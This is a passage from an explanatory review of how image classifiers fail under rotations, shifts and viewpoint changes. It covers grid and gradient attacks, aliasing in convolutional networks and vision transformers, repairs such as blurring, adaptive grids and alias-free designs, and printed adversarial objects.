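| ImageNet | 75.96% | 63.39% | 60.42% | 44.98% | 31.42% |

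Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts on all three datasets, and combining the two reduced it further, most of all on MNIST. Shifts alone lowered the MNIST network's accuracy by about 10 percentage points and rotations alone by about 28, but together they lowered it by 73. Testing each transformation separately would therefore have missed failures on at least 35% of the digits, which the network classified correctly under every shift on the grid and every rotation but misclassified under some combination of the two.

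The second column matters for ordinary use, where nobody is searching for mistakes. A single random rotation and shift lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network by more than 30 points and that of the ImageNet network by about 13.

Standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet uses randomly cropped images, so these networks had already been trained on some shifted images. For networks trained without random cropping, accuracy under the full grid search fell further, to 1.86% on CIFAR-10 and 16.52% on ImageNet.

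### Why gradients do badly here

The gradient search was the most sophisticated of the three and did the least damage.

| Dataset | Gradient search, 200 steps | Worst of ten random tries | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as a single random transformation, which left it at 60.93% and 63.39% respectively. The 200 steps were enough to cross the allowed range twice, so the search was not limited by the number of steps.

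Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and sideways shift for a few random images from each dataset. The surfaces had many local maxima, many of them low, whereas the maxima in Mądry and colleagues' pixel attacks had similar heights. Gradient ascent therefore often stops at an image the network still classifies correctly. The MNIST surfaces had fewer maxima but large flat areas, where the gradient barely guides the search.

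The small number of parameters seems to make this worse. The attack can change only one angle and two shifts, so a search that can't increase the loss any further in one direction has few others to try.

Interpolation may also play a part. In the interpolation formula, a tiny sideways shift changes the new pixel value only through the differences between neighbouring pixels. The gradient therefore reflects only the pixels within about one pixel of each position, while the attacker on ImageNet may shift the image by 24 pixels. A shift that large can move quite different content into each position, and the gradient carries little information about how the network will respond to it.

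The angles that fool a network are scattered rather than in one continuous range. Engstrom and colleagues found this by marking every angle on the grid that caused an error, for 50 random images from each dataset. A network may misclassify an image at one angle, classify it correctly a few degrees further on, and then misclassify it again.

Random guessing works because many images have a lot of transformations that fool the classifier, but it works better on some images than on others. If every CIFAR-10 image were as vulnerable as the average one, ten independent tries would leave accuracy below 1%, but it was actually 20%. Most images are misclassified at only a small share of the grid points, while a sizeable minority are misclassified at a fifth of them or more. The grid search catches many of the rarer failures, though it can also miss some between its points.

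Gradient search has the same problem outside classification. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, studied a system that helps an aircraft land. A network locates the runway's corners in a camera image, and a second program computes the aircraft's position from them. When they attacked the system by rotating the image, Auto-PGD often did worse than random sampling, so testing only with gradients would have made the system seem safer than it was.

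### Cropping and black borders

The networks fail even when a rotation doesn't cut off any of the object. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues placed each picture on a larger black canvas, so that nothing left the frame, and trained new networks on the enlarged images. Under the grid search, accuracy still fell from 91.81% to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 15.38% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is less than half of the 31.42% measured with cropping.

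Cropping may still explain some of the damage from shifts on CIFAR-10. Shifts alone left accuracy at 83.38% on the canvas, compared with 66.17% when part of the picture was cropped. Rotations did more damage on the canvas, leaving accuracy at 12.44% instead of 24.71%. On ImageNet, both shifts and rotations did more damage on the canvas, so loss of content cannot be the main cause.

Networks are still fooled when the corners left empty by rotating and shifting an image aren't black. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, the team filled these areas with a mirror image of the picture, and the grid search reduced accuracy to 5.37%, compared with 8.08% for black. However, part of the apparent resistance to rotation of a network trained on rotated and shifted images with black borders came from familiarity with those borders. Its accuracy under the grid search was 59.87% with black borders but only 40.55%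 with mirrored ones.

A more recent test avoids both problems, though only for shifts. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, used shifts that wrap around, so whatever leaves one side of the image reappears on the other. When the shift is a whole number of pixels, it loses no content, adds no border and needs no interpolation, but it leaves a seam where the old edges meet. The worst such shift on their grid reduced the ImageNet accuracy of XCiT-Small, a vision transformer, from 82.0% to 70.9%. The accuracy of a smaller version fell from 70.4% to 50.9%.

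### Adding a pixel attack

Training against pixel attacks does little to protect a network from rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues tested networks trained on ℓ∞ adversarial examples. Under the grid search, the CIFAR-10 network classified 6.02% of images correctly, not much better than the ordinary network's 2.80%. On MNIST, the adversarially trained network did far worse than the ordinary one, with 1.20% accuracy compared with 26.02%. With shifts alone, its accuracy was 34.13%, compared with 89.80% for the ordinary network. Training on faint noise had apparently made the MNIST network more dependent on the digit's position.

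The team also combined the two attacks by running PGD on images that they had already rotated and shifted. This reduced accuracy by roughly the sum of the reductions from each attack alone, as one would expect if the two exploit largely different weaknesses. A network's score on a ranking such as RobustBench, which tests changes to pixel values, is therefore a poor guide to how accurately it will classify images from a tilted camera.

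### Searching more efficiently on large networks

Grid search becomes slow again when the attacker adds another parameter, such as scale. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces GeoRobust, a tool that chooses its test points more carefully, without using gradients.

The tool relies on a limit to how fast the margin can change as the picture moves, known as a Lipschitz constant and written K here. If the margin at one transformation is m, then

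margin at distance r from it ≥ m − K × r

Suppose the margin is 2 when the picture is upright and can change by at most 0.1 per degree of rotation. Then no rotation of less than 20 degrees can cause an error, so there is no need to test those angles one by one.

Computing K exactly for a deep network is usually impractical, so GeoRobust adapts DIRECT, a search algorithm from 1993 that doesn't need it. The algorithm treats the allowed transformations as a box with one side per parameter and tests the transformation at the centre. It then cuts the box into thirds and tests the new centres. In each round, it divides the boxes that could contain the lowest margin for some value of K. These boxes either have a low margin at the centre or are large enough that the margin could be much lower far from the centre. Unlike a gradient search, the algorithm keeps exploring new regions, so it cannot stay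 stuck at a local minimum.

If K is finite, the search must eventually come as close as desired to the worst transformation. After T rounds with n parameters, each scaled from 0 to 1, the remaining gap is below K × (T + 1)^(−1/n). This bound shrinks slowly; with four parameters, halving the guaranteed gap takes about 16 times as many rounds.

In practice the search is much quicker. Wang and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels and scale changes of up to 10%. Using GeoRobust, they put the network's robust accuracy at 46% after about 1,300 tests per image, which took 4.5 seconds. A grid of 100,000 transformations gave the same 46% but took more than four minutes. Random sampling with 8,000 tries missed some of the failures and gave 49%.

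The team then attacked 18 ImageNet classifiers with the same set of transformations. The table shows eight of them.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 78.4% | 54.0% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 79.4% | 53.8% |
| Vision transformer, 32-pixel patches | 88 | 75.6% | 23.4% |
| Vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | 86 | 81.4% | 41.2% |
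| Large vision transformer, 16-pixel patches | 300 | 83.4% | 49.2% |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2% | 34.6% |
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6% | 65.6% |

The best of the 18 models, the large version of BEiT, still lost 20 points. BEiT is a vision transformer whose training includes predicting hidden parts of images. An Inception v3 trained against pixel attacks kept 30.6%, hardly more than the ordinary version's 28.2%, which agrees with Engstrom and colleagues' earlier finding.

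Wang and colleagues conclude that networks with more parameters are generally more robust to these transformations, and that adding layers helps more than widening them. But robustness is only loosely related to parameter count. ResNet-50 has only slightly more parameters than ResNet-34 but kept five times the accuracy, and it beat a vision transformer more than ten times its size. Differences in training may matter as much as size. Patch size may matter too, since the two smaller vision transformers have nearly the same number of parameters and the one with finer patches did much better.

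GeoRobust also reports a "verified" accuracy, 58.2% for the large BEiT, but this is not strictly a certified accuracy. The tool estimates K from the steepest slope between the points it has tested, and the margin could fall more steeply elsewhere. The figure therefore relies on a careful estimate of the worst case, and a transformation the tool did not test could still fool the classifier on an image counted as verified.

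Searches this broad seem to be rare for newer classifiers. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025), a review of large vision models, says that researchers test defences against too few kinds of attack, and recommends adding spatially distorted images. Large networks clearly lose less accuracy than the small ones of 2017, but it remains uncertain how much the best current classifiers would lose under the worst rotation.

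### Is 30 degrees a small change?

A 30-degree tilt is easy to see, and few ImageNet photographs are that crooked, so the networks may be failing partly because they were not trained on such images. The reported drops in accuracy depend on the range of rotations and shifts that Engstrom and colleagues allowed, and a narrower range would have left higher accuracies.

But the change only has to preserve the correct label, and a horse in a tilted photograph is still a horse. Nearly all the rotated and shifted digits also keep their labels. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a network on randomly rotated and shifted digits, it classified 95.79% of MNIST images correctly under the same grid search, so the moved digits must still contain what a classifier needs to tell them apart.

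The angles that fool a network are scattered, and networks often fail at a moderate angle but succeed at a larger one. This also counts against the idea that networks fail only because extreme tilts are unfamiliar, since we would then expect a network to be right up to some angle and wrong beyond it.

Much smaller movements can also cause errors. The transformations that Fawzi and Frossard found to fool classifiers on CIFAR-10 were often hard to notice, as were some that Kanbak and colleagues found on ImageNet. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tries to prove that networks withstand simulated camera movements. For a camera roll of at most 5 degrees, the proof succeeded in 69% of cases on CIFAR-10, 61% on MNIST and none on a set of traffic signs. A failed proof does not mean that a rotation fools the network, and many of the traffic-sign runs exceeded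 their time limit. But the results don't rule out errors on traffic signs at angles that a driver would hardly notice.

How much rotation to allow depends on where the classifier will work. A scanner that holds each page straight may never tilt it by more than a degree or two. For an aircraft, Theau and Ducoffe associate rotations of up to 5 degrees with ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence, and 10 to 15 degrees with heavy turbulence or tight approaches. Airliners rarely bank beyond 30 degrees, so a landing system has to handle roughly that range, even though it looks excessive for ordinary photographs.

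## Why networks are not invariant to shifts and rotations

Shifting an image can fool convolutional networks, even though their inventors designed them to ignore position. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, the worst shift lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks by between 10 and 26 percentage points. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) cites Kunihiko Fukushima, whose neocognitron of the 1980s inspired the modern designs. Fukushima wrote that moving a pattern leaves the response of the final layer unchanged. Standard training also encourages networks to ignore position by using random crops.

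### From equivariance to invariance

Write T for a shift and f for a layer of a network, or for the whole network. Two properties are easy to confuse:

equivariance: f(T(x)) = T(f(x))

invariance: f(T(x)) = f(x)

Convolution is equivariant, so if a cat's ear moves from the top left corner of an image to the bottom right, a filter that detects the ear responds just as strongly, but at the new position. A classifier needs to be invariant, because the answer should be "cat" in both cases.

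Adding up a filter's responses over all positions turns equivariance into invariance. If the responses are 4, 0, 0 before the shift and 0, 0, 4 after it, the total is 4 both times. ResNet-50 and many other networks end with global average pooling, which divides this total by the number of positions. VGG-16 instead gives each position its own weights in the final layers, so position matters again. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) replaced those layers with global average pooling. The average relative loss of performance under shifts fell from 0.09 to 0.05, and the remaining sensitivity rose and fell in a regular pattern as the image moved.

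### What a single pixel can do

Azulay and Weiss measured how often a one-pixel change alters a network's top prediction. They used six trained networks and 1,000 random ImageNet photographs, and changed the photographs in four ways:

- **Crop.** They cut a random square out of the photograph, enlarged or shrank it to the network's input size, and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel.
- **Black surround.** They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it on a black 224 by 224 canvas, and moved it by one pixel.
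- **Filled surround.** They did the same but filled the canvas with colours spread outward from the photograph's edge.
- **Resizing.** They left the shrunken photograph in place and made it one pixel larger.

The table shows how often the top prediction changed under two of these procedures. Two software libraries supply separately trained copies of VGG-16 and ResNet-50.

| Network | Library | Crop | Black surround |
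|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | PyTorch | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG-16 | Keras | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | PyTorch | 6.1% | 20% |
| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

Azulay and Weiss applied one fixed change, too small for a person to see, to each image. The prediction changed for 5% to 14% of ordinary crops and for up to 30% of shrunken photographs, which is the figure people often cite. A changed prediction isn't always a new error, since the first prediction may have been wrong. On the other hand, Azulay and Weiss didn't search for a harmful shift, as Engstrom and colleagues did, and such a search could have found more failures.

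Azulay and Weiss distinguish between full and partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, while a partially invariant system does so only for patterns like those in its training set. The architecture was supposed to provide full invariance. The results rule that out, even if the networks never saw a small photograph on a black canvas during training, because full invariance would also hold for unfamiliar images.

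### Keeping every second position

The argument from equivariance assumes that a layer computes a response at every position and keeps them all, but real networks discard most of these responses. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps every second position in each direction, which leaves a quarter of the values. This saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the picture.

Suppose a filter outputs 1 where it finds its feature and 0 elsewhere, and the next layer keeps only the even positions. If the feature appears once, at an even position, the next layer keeps the 1. If the input shifts by one position, the 1 lands on an odd position and is discarded.

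| Step | Pulse at position 4 | Pulse at position 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses at positions 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Kept without blurring (positions 4 and 6) | 1, 0; total 1 | 0, 0; total 0 |
| Blurred with weights ¼, ½, ¼ | ¼, ½, ¼, 0 | 0, ¼, ½, ¼ |
| Kept after blurring | ½, 0; total ½ | ¼, ¼; total ½ |

Without blurring, the feature vanishes when the image moves by one pixel. With blurring first, the total is ½ wherever the pulse lies.

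Signal processing has a general rule for this, the sampling theorem: samples capture a signal completely only if they come at least twice as often as its fastest oscillation. When they are further apart, fine detail shows up as something else, as when a filmed wheel seems to turn backwards. This is aliasing. If a layer's response r does satisfy the theorem, the values at the kept positions xᵢ determine the value at every other position x through some fixed interpolation function B, and Azulay and Weiss use this to show that the total is safe:

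r(x) = sum over i of B(x − xᵢ) · r(xᵢ)

total of r over all positions = K × total of r over the kept positions

K is the constant sum of B over all positions. The total on the left doesn't change when the image moves, so the total over the kept positions can't change either.

The strides of successive layers multiply, so in InceptionResNetV2, one of the six networks, the final layer has only one position for every 60 pixels in each direction. Exact invariance is therefore guaranteed only when the horizontal and vertical shifts are both multiples of 60, which is true of 1 in 3,600 shifts. This also explains the regular pattern in the modified VGG-16, whose output recovers whenever the shift realigns the image with the pooling windows. A network may fail at one shift and succeed at a larger one.

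Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the outputs of intermediate layers to find where in the network the sensitivity to shifts arises. A one-pixel shift changed the prediction less than 5% of the time when the classifier was trained on an early layer, and this rate increased with depth.

### Why blurring is only a partial remedy

If a network contained only convolutions, blurring before each subsampling step would solve the problem. But networks also apply a nonlinear function after most convolutions, usually ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The layer often subtracts a threshold first.

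Suppose a network subtracts 0.3 from each kept value of the blurred pulse before applying ReLU. With the pulse at position 4, the values ½ and 0 become 0.2 and 0. With the pulse at position 5, the two values of ¼ both become 0. The totals were equal before this step, but now they are 0.2 and 0. Azulay and Weiss give a similar example with a wider blur, and another with a theoretically perfect one. The totals change because ReLU acts on each value separately, and the individual values still depend on the pulse's position after blurring, even though their total does not. ReLU also adds sharp corners to the signal, which create new fine detail that the next subsampling step distorts.

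### Photographs have a point of view

Training on shifted images could still teach a network to ignore shifts. *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kauderer-Abrams, 2018) found that such training matters more than the network's design, at least on MNIST digits. A network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, was much less sensitive to shifts than one with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained on centred digits.

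The test digits there closely resembled the training digits. ImageNet is more varied, but its photographers tended to centre the subject and fill the frame with it. Nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers, for instance, are close-ups of a centred face. A network can fit such pictures perfectly while learning invariance only to the shifts and changes in size that occur among them.

Azulay and Weiss tested this explanation by using ResNet-50's internal features to measure how closely each photograph resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the prediction for the most typical photographs, but it did so nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even with ordinary crops. Predictions also changed less often when the embedded photograph was larger. About 10% changed when it was close to the network's input size, compared with about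 30% for the newer networks when it was 100 pixels across.

Training on shifted images can make a network partly, but not fully, invariant to shifts. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) trained a ResNet-18 on randomly shifted CIFAR-10 images. The network then gave a test image and its shifted copy the same label 97.8% of the time, but only 84.9% of the time when the test images were turned upside down. It had learned to mostly ignore the position of upright objects, and this carried over only partly to upside-down ones.

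### Repairs inside the network

The most direct fix is to stop subsampling. Azulay and Weiss built a perfectly invariant network for CIFAR-10 this way. Its accuracy was about 80%, similar to that of a matching network with subsampling. On larger images this approach takes too much computation, because the later layers of a network with four or five subsampling steps would have to process hundreds of times as many positions.

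#### Blurring

Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, restored the blur that designers had mostly given up in favour of max pooling, which takes the largest value in each small window and gave better accuracy. Max pooling consists of two operations, taking the maximum at every position and then subsampling, and Zhang put a blur between them. For the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, ordinary max pooling over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. After a shift of one position it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur, the two results are ½, 1, ½, 1 and ¾, ¾, ¾, ¾, which differ less from each other and have the same total.

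On CIFAR-10, a VGG network trained without shifted images gave two shifted copies of an image the same label 88.1% of the time. The widest blur raised this to 98.1% and added about 12% to the running time. On ImageNet, blurring raised ResNet-50's consistency less, from 89.20% to 91.31%, and its accuracy from 76.16% to 77.04%. Zhang left the first subsampling step of ResNet-50 unblurred to save computation, which may partly explain the smaller gain. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred networks on shrunken photographs, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of predictions.

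Zhang also let training adjust the blur weights. Accuracy stayed the same, but consistency on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. Training rewards correct answers on the training images, which apparently does little by itself to preserve a good blur.

#### Adaptive grids

Chaman and Dokmanić left the signal sharp and changed which positions the network keeps. With a stride of 2, an image has four possible grids, which combine even or odd rows with even or odd columns. Shifting the image by one pixel moves the same values from one grid to another. Their layer computes the ℓ2 norm of the values on each grid and keeps the grid with the largest norm. In the pulse example, it keeps the even positions when the pulse is at 4 and the odd positions when it is at 5, so the total is 1 both times. Because the kept values are identical, not just similar, they stay identical after ReLU.

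In tests with shifts that wrap around, networks with adaptive grids had 100% consistency, even before training and on upside-down images. An ordinary ResNet-18 had 90.88% consistency on CIFAR-10 and 80.39% on ImageNet. Adaptive grids also raised its accuracy by about two points on both datasets. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) trains the network to choose the grid.

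The method works for whole-pixel shifts because they only reorder the grids. A half-pixel shift creates new values by interpolation, so no grid in the shifted image matches one in the original. *UNet-AF* (2026), which builds shift-equivariant networks for image restoration, therefore rejects adaptive grids and prevents aliasing instead.

#### Alias-free networks

To handle shifts by a fraction of a pixel, a network must treat its pixels as samples of a continuous image and satisfy the sampling theorem at every step. In subsampling layers, blurring before subsampling is enough. In nonlinear layers, the network upsamples to a finer grid, applies the nonlinear function, removes detail too fine for the original grid, and then downsamples.

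With ReLU this still leaves a small error, because its sharp corner creates detail too fine for any grid. Polynomials avoid this error. Squaring a signal, for example, at most doubles its highest frequency, so a grid twice as fine can hold the result exactly. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) combines these steps with polynomial activation functions and proves that the resulting network is invariant to both whole-pixel and fractional shifts.

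### Wrap-around shifts and camera shifts

These guarantees hold for wrap-around shifts, in which nothing leaves the picture. When a real camera turns slightly to the right, it loses a strip of the scene on the left and gains a new one on the right. The two images contain different information, and no sampling rule can make a network invariant to this change. Chaman and Dokmanić note that the differences start at the edge, but each layer amplifies them and spreads them across the image. When they tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with shifted crops, adaptive grids raised consistency only from 90.81% to 95.12%.

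In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested whether large modern networks handle camera shifts better. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays in view under every shift, and moved the 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel image. Two of the networks, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, were trained on very large collections. DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and OpenCLIP learned from two billion images with captions. Both turn an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, which other programs can use for tasks such as classification and search.

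They therefore measured changes in both the label and the representation. To detect a change in representation, they searched 1,300 photographs of the same class for the one with the most similar representation. If the shifted image retrieved a different photograph than the original did, they counted the representation as changed. The table shows the share of images for which at least one shift by a single pixel caused a change.

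| Network | Accuracy | Label changed | Nearest photograph changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 74.9% | 2.7% | 10.2% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

The figure of roughly 40% for DINOv2 and OpenCLIP in Shifman and Weiss's abstract, shown in the last column, is how often the most similar image changed, not an error rate. This is a strict standard, because among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, several may be almost equally similar to the original, and a tiny change in the representation can swap the first and second. The labels changed much less often. A randomly chosen one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label on 2.4% of images and OpenCLIP's on 5.6%.

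Still, some of the changes are more than harmless near-ties. For one photograph of a golf ball, the probability DINOv2 assigned to the correct label swung widely as the crop moved sideways by a few pixels. When an attacker could shift the crop by up to nine pixels, DINOv2's label changed on 15.8% of images. Training on huge collections of images reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The alias-free network was steadier than either large model, though less accurate than DINOv2, and its guarantee for wrap-around shifts did not fully carry over to shifted crops.

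### Choosing the same crop every time

Shifman and Weiss's remedy, the last row of the table, changes the input and leaves the network as it is. Their program scores every crop of a fixed size within the image from its pixels alone, and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. The shifted image contains nearly all the same crops, so the same crop usually scores highest, and the network then receives exactly the same input as before.

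The same crop must always get the same score, but the score doesn't have to be based on finding the object. Multiplying the crop by a fixed pattern of random numbers and taking a remainder works nearly as well as using a blob-detecting filter.

The method fails when the winning crop lies so close to the edge that some shift pushes it out of view, or when a better crop comes into view. Suppose the image is n pixels wide, the crop is k pixels wide, and the attacker may shift by up to Δ pixels. Then n − k + 1 + 2Δ crop positions in each direction appear in at least one shifted version, and n − k + 1 − 2Δ appear in all of them. If the winner is equally likely to be anywhere,

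chance that no shift changes the chosen crop ≥ ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

For a 256-pixel image, a 150-pixel crop and a shift of one pixel, the bound is (105/109)², or about 93%. With the 224-pixel images and 140-pixel crops used in the experiments, it is 91% for a one-pixel shift but only 42% for nine pixels. Smaller crops improve the bound but contain less of the picture, which is why accuracy falls slightly. The bound is an average over images under an assumption about the scores, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular photograph. It also covers only whole-pixel shifts.

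If the crops can wrap around the image edge, every whole-pixel wrap-around shift leaves the set of crops unchanged, so the guarantee becomes complete. DINOv2 kept an accuracy of 83.9% in this version without retraining.

### The patch grid in vision transformers

A vision transformer subsamples more abruptly than a convolutional network. Michaeli and Soudry point out that cutting an image into 16-pixel patches amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16. When the image moves by one pixel, every patch loses a column of pixels on one side and gains one on the other. When the image moves by 16 pixels, the patches keep their contents but receive different position codes. Some newer transformers encode only the distance between patches, which deals with the change in position codes but not the change in patch contents.

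Michaeli and Soudry's Alias-Free ViT removes each of these causes. It replaces the single large stride with a series of small ones, each with a blur, and drops the position codes. It applies nonlinear functions on a finer grid, as the alias-free convolutional network does. It also changes attention, the step in which a transformer combines information from different patches. It uses XCiT's variant, which multiplies two channels of the representation position by position and sums the products over the whole image. A shift moves both channels together, so the sum stays the same.

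The table compares three versions of XCiT-Small on ImageNet under wrap-around shifts. "Same label" means that the model predicts the same label after a random shift. The worst whole-pixel shift is the worst among all shifts of up to six pixels in each direction, and the worst half-pixel shift is the worst on a grid of half-pixel steps up to three pixels.

| | Ordinary | Adaptive grid | Alias-free |
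|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unshifted | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Same label, whole-pixel shift | 91.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Same label, half-pixel shift | 89.8% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy, worst whole-pixel shift | 70.9% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy, worst half-pixel shift | 71.3% | 78.2% | 81.1% |
| Training time | 69 hours | 98 hours | 487 hours |

The alias-free version loses less than one point of accuracy under the worst shift, while the ordinary version loses eleven. It falls just short of full consistency because Michaeli and Soudry kept GELU, a common smooth nonlinear function, instead of using polynomials. In a smaller model, polynomials gave nearly perfect consistency but lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 65.8%. The Alias-Free ViT also did better than the other transformers they tested under camera shifts, which its design does not specifically address. However, it takes seven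 times as long to train, which is a serious obstacle to wider use. Michaeli and Soudry attribute most of this to moving between grids with Fourier transforms, which current hardware runs inefficiently.

An easier option is to run an existing transformer several times with the patch grid in different places and average the results. In *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, Ercan (2026) did this with four grid positions for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. With DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 52.90% to 53.53%, while the running time quadrupled. Averaging over four ordinary shifts gave 53.22%. The patch grid evidently still affects DINOv3, but these average scores don't measure how much the worst grid position could change a prediction.

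### Why rotation is harder

Ordinary convolution is not equivariant to rotation, so a network's sensitivity to rotations is not puzzling in the way its sensitivity to shifts is. A filter that responds to vertical edges barely responds to the same edge turned horizontal. Unless the designer addresses this, the network has to learn each feature separately in every orientation it may appear in.

Reducing aliasing helps a little with small rotations. When an image rotates by a degree or two, each small region mostly just shifts, so a network that tolerates small shifts should tolerate small rotations better. In Zhang's tests on short clips where a picture rotates slightly from frame to frame, ResNet-50's label changed between consecutive frames 6.79% of the time, and 5.67% with the widest blur used on ImageNet.

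A rotation-equivariant network applies every filter in several orientations with the same weights. If it uses four orientations, a quarter turn apart, then when the image makes a quarter turn, the responses to each version of the filter turn with it and become the responses to the next version. The sum over all positions and orientations therefore stays the same. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (2026) applies the same principle to vision transformers, for rotations and mirror images.

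On a square grid of pixels, rotation equivariance can be exact only for quarter turns. If an image is rotated around the centre of one pixel without interpolation, the neighbouring pixel at (1, 0) must land on a pixel at distance 1 from the centre, and the only such positions are (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Some other angles work for particular pixels. A turn of about 53.13 degrees moves (5, 0) exactly to (3, 4), but it moves (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8), which is between pixels. At any angle other than a multiple of 90 degrees, rotating the image or the network's filters requires interpolation, so equivariance is at best approximate.

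Subsampling can break a network's symmetry even under quarter turns. For example, a layer might keep the first and third values in a row of four. After a turn that reverses the row, the layer instead keeps the values that were originally fourth and second.

Engstrom and colleagues attacked classifiers with rotations of up to 30 degrees. Exact equivariance to 90-degree turns gives no guarantee against rotations this small. It is more useful for images with no natural upright position, such as those taken through a microscope.

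The other approach is to rotate each image to a standard pose before classifying it, much as crop selection standardizes position. Kauderer-Abrams describes the best-known version, the spatial transformer network, in which an added layer learns to estimate and apply a transformation that centres each image's relevant content and turns it upright. If the estimates were perfect, the classifier would receive the same picture at every rotation, apart from interpolation effects and whatever the frame cut off. But this layer is itself an ordinary trained network, so an attacker can look for an angle at which it estimates the pose wrongly and passes a tilted image to the classifier.

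## Physical objects, new viewpoints and vision-language models

In the attacks described so far, the attacker alters an image file and passes it straight to the classifier. In a physical attack, the attacker can alter only the object. A camera then records it from a distance and angle, and under lighting, that the attacker does not control.

### Patterns that survive a change of view

Ordinary pixel attacks often fail when the viewpoint changes. In the linear example, a faint pattern had a large effect because its signs matched those of the weights, pixel by pixel. If the camera turns a little, the pattern lands on different pixels and many of its signs no longer match. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier experiments in which adversarial images often stopped working after minor transformations, which suggested that real systems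 might not be at risk.

Their own method, expectation over transformation, brings the camera into the optimisation. Let t be one way of viewing the altered image or object x′, such as a particular rotation, distance and brightness. The attacker picks a wrong label l and a range of views, and looks for the x′ that maximises

average over views t of [log P(l | t(x′)) − λ · distance(t(x′), t(x))]

P(l | t(x′)) is the probability the network gives to label l in that view. The second term keeps the altered version looking like the original, and λ sets its weight. The distance uses a colour scale where equal steps look about equally large to people.

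Nobody can compute the average over all views exactly, so each step of projected gradient descent uses the average gradient from a random batch of views (40 for solid objects). Changes that help in one view and hurt in another largely cancel, so the steps build up a pattern that works in most views.

To attack with a solid object, the attacker changes its texture, the colours on its surface. When the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, so the picture is Mx + b, where x is the texture, M is a matrix and b is the background. This makes it easy to propagate the gradient from the picture back to the texture, but the program has to recompute M and b for each new pose.

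Engstrom and colleagues used rotation as the attack in their tests, and one misclassified angle was enough to count an image as a failure. With a printed object, rotation is an obstacle for the attacker, because the object should fool the network from nearly every angle.

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels. They tested flat images under rotations of up to 22.5 degrees combined with shifts, rescaling, noise and changes in brightness, and they tested rendered objects in any orientation. They then had two objects printed in colour, a turtle meant to be classified as a rifle and a baseball meant to be classified as an espresso. For these objects, they added camera noise, stronger lighting changes and the printer's colour errors to the set of variations.

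| Altered item | Tested on | Target label | Other wrong label | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 1,000 random transformations each | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% |
| 200 rendered objects | 100 random poses each | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% |
| Printed turtle | 100 photographs | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Printed baseball | 100 photographs | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network labelled photographs of the unaltered prints correctly every time. When it did not label the altered turtle a rifle, it often gave a related label, such as revolver or holster.

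The team printed only two objects and photographed them while walking around them, instead of choosing viewpoints at random. The attack also relied on full access to the network. Fooling the classifier from more views took larger changes. The average change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for the rendered objects than for the flat images, and some of the patterns are noticeable. Still, the experiment showed that a change of viewpoint is not enough to protect a classifier.

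### Ordinary objects in unusual poses

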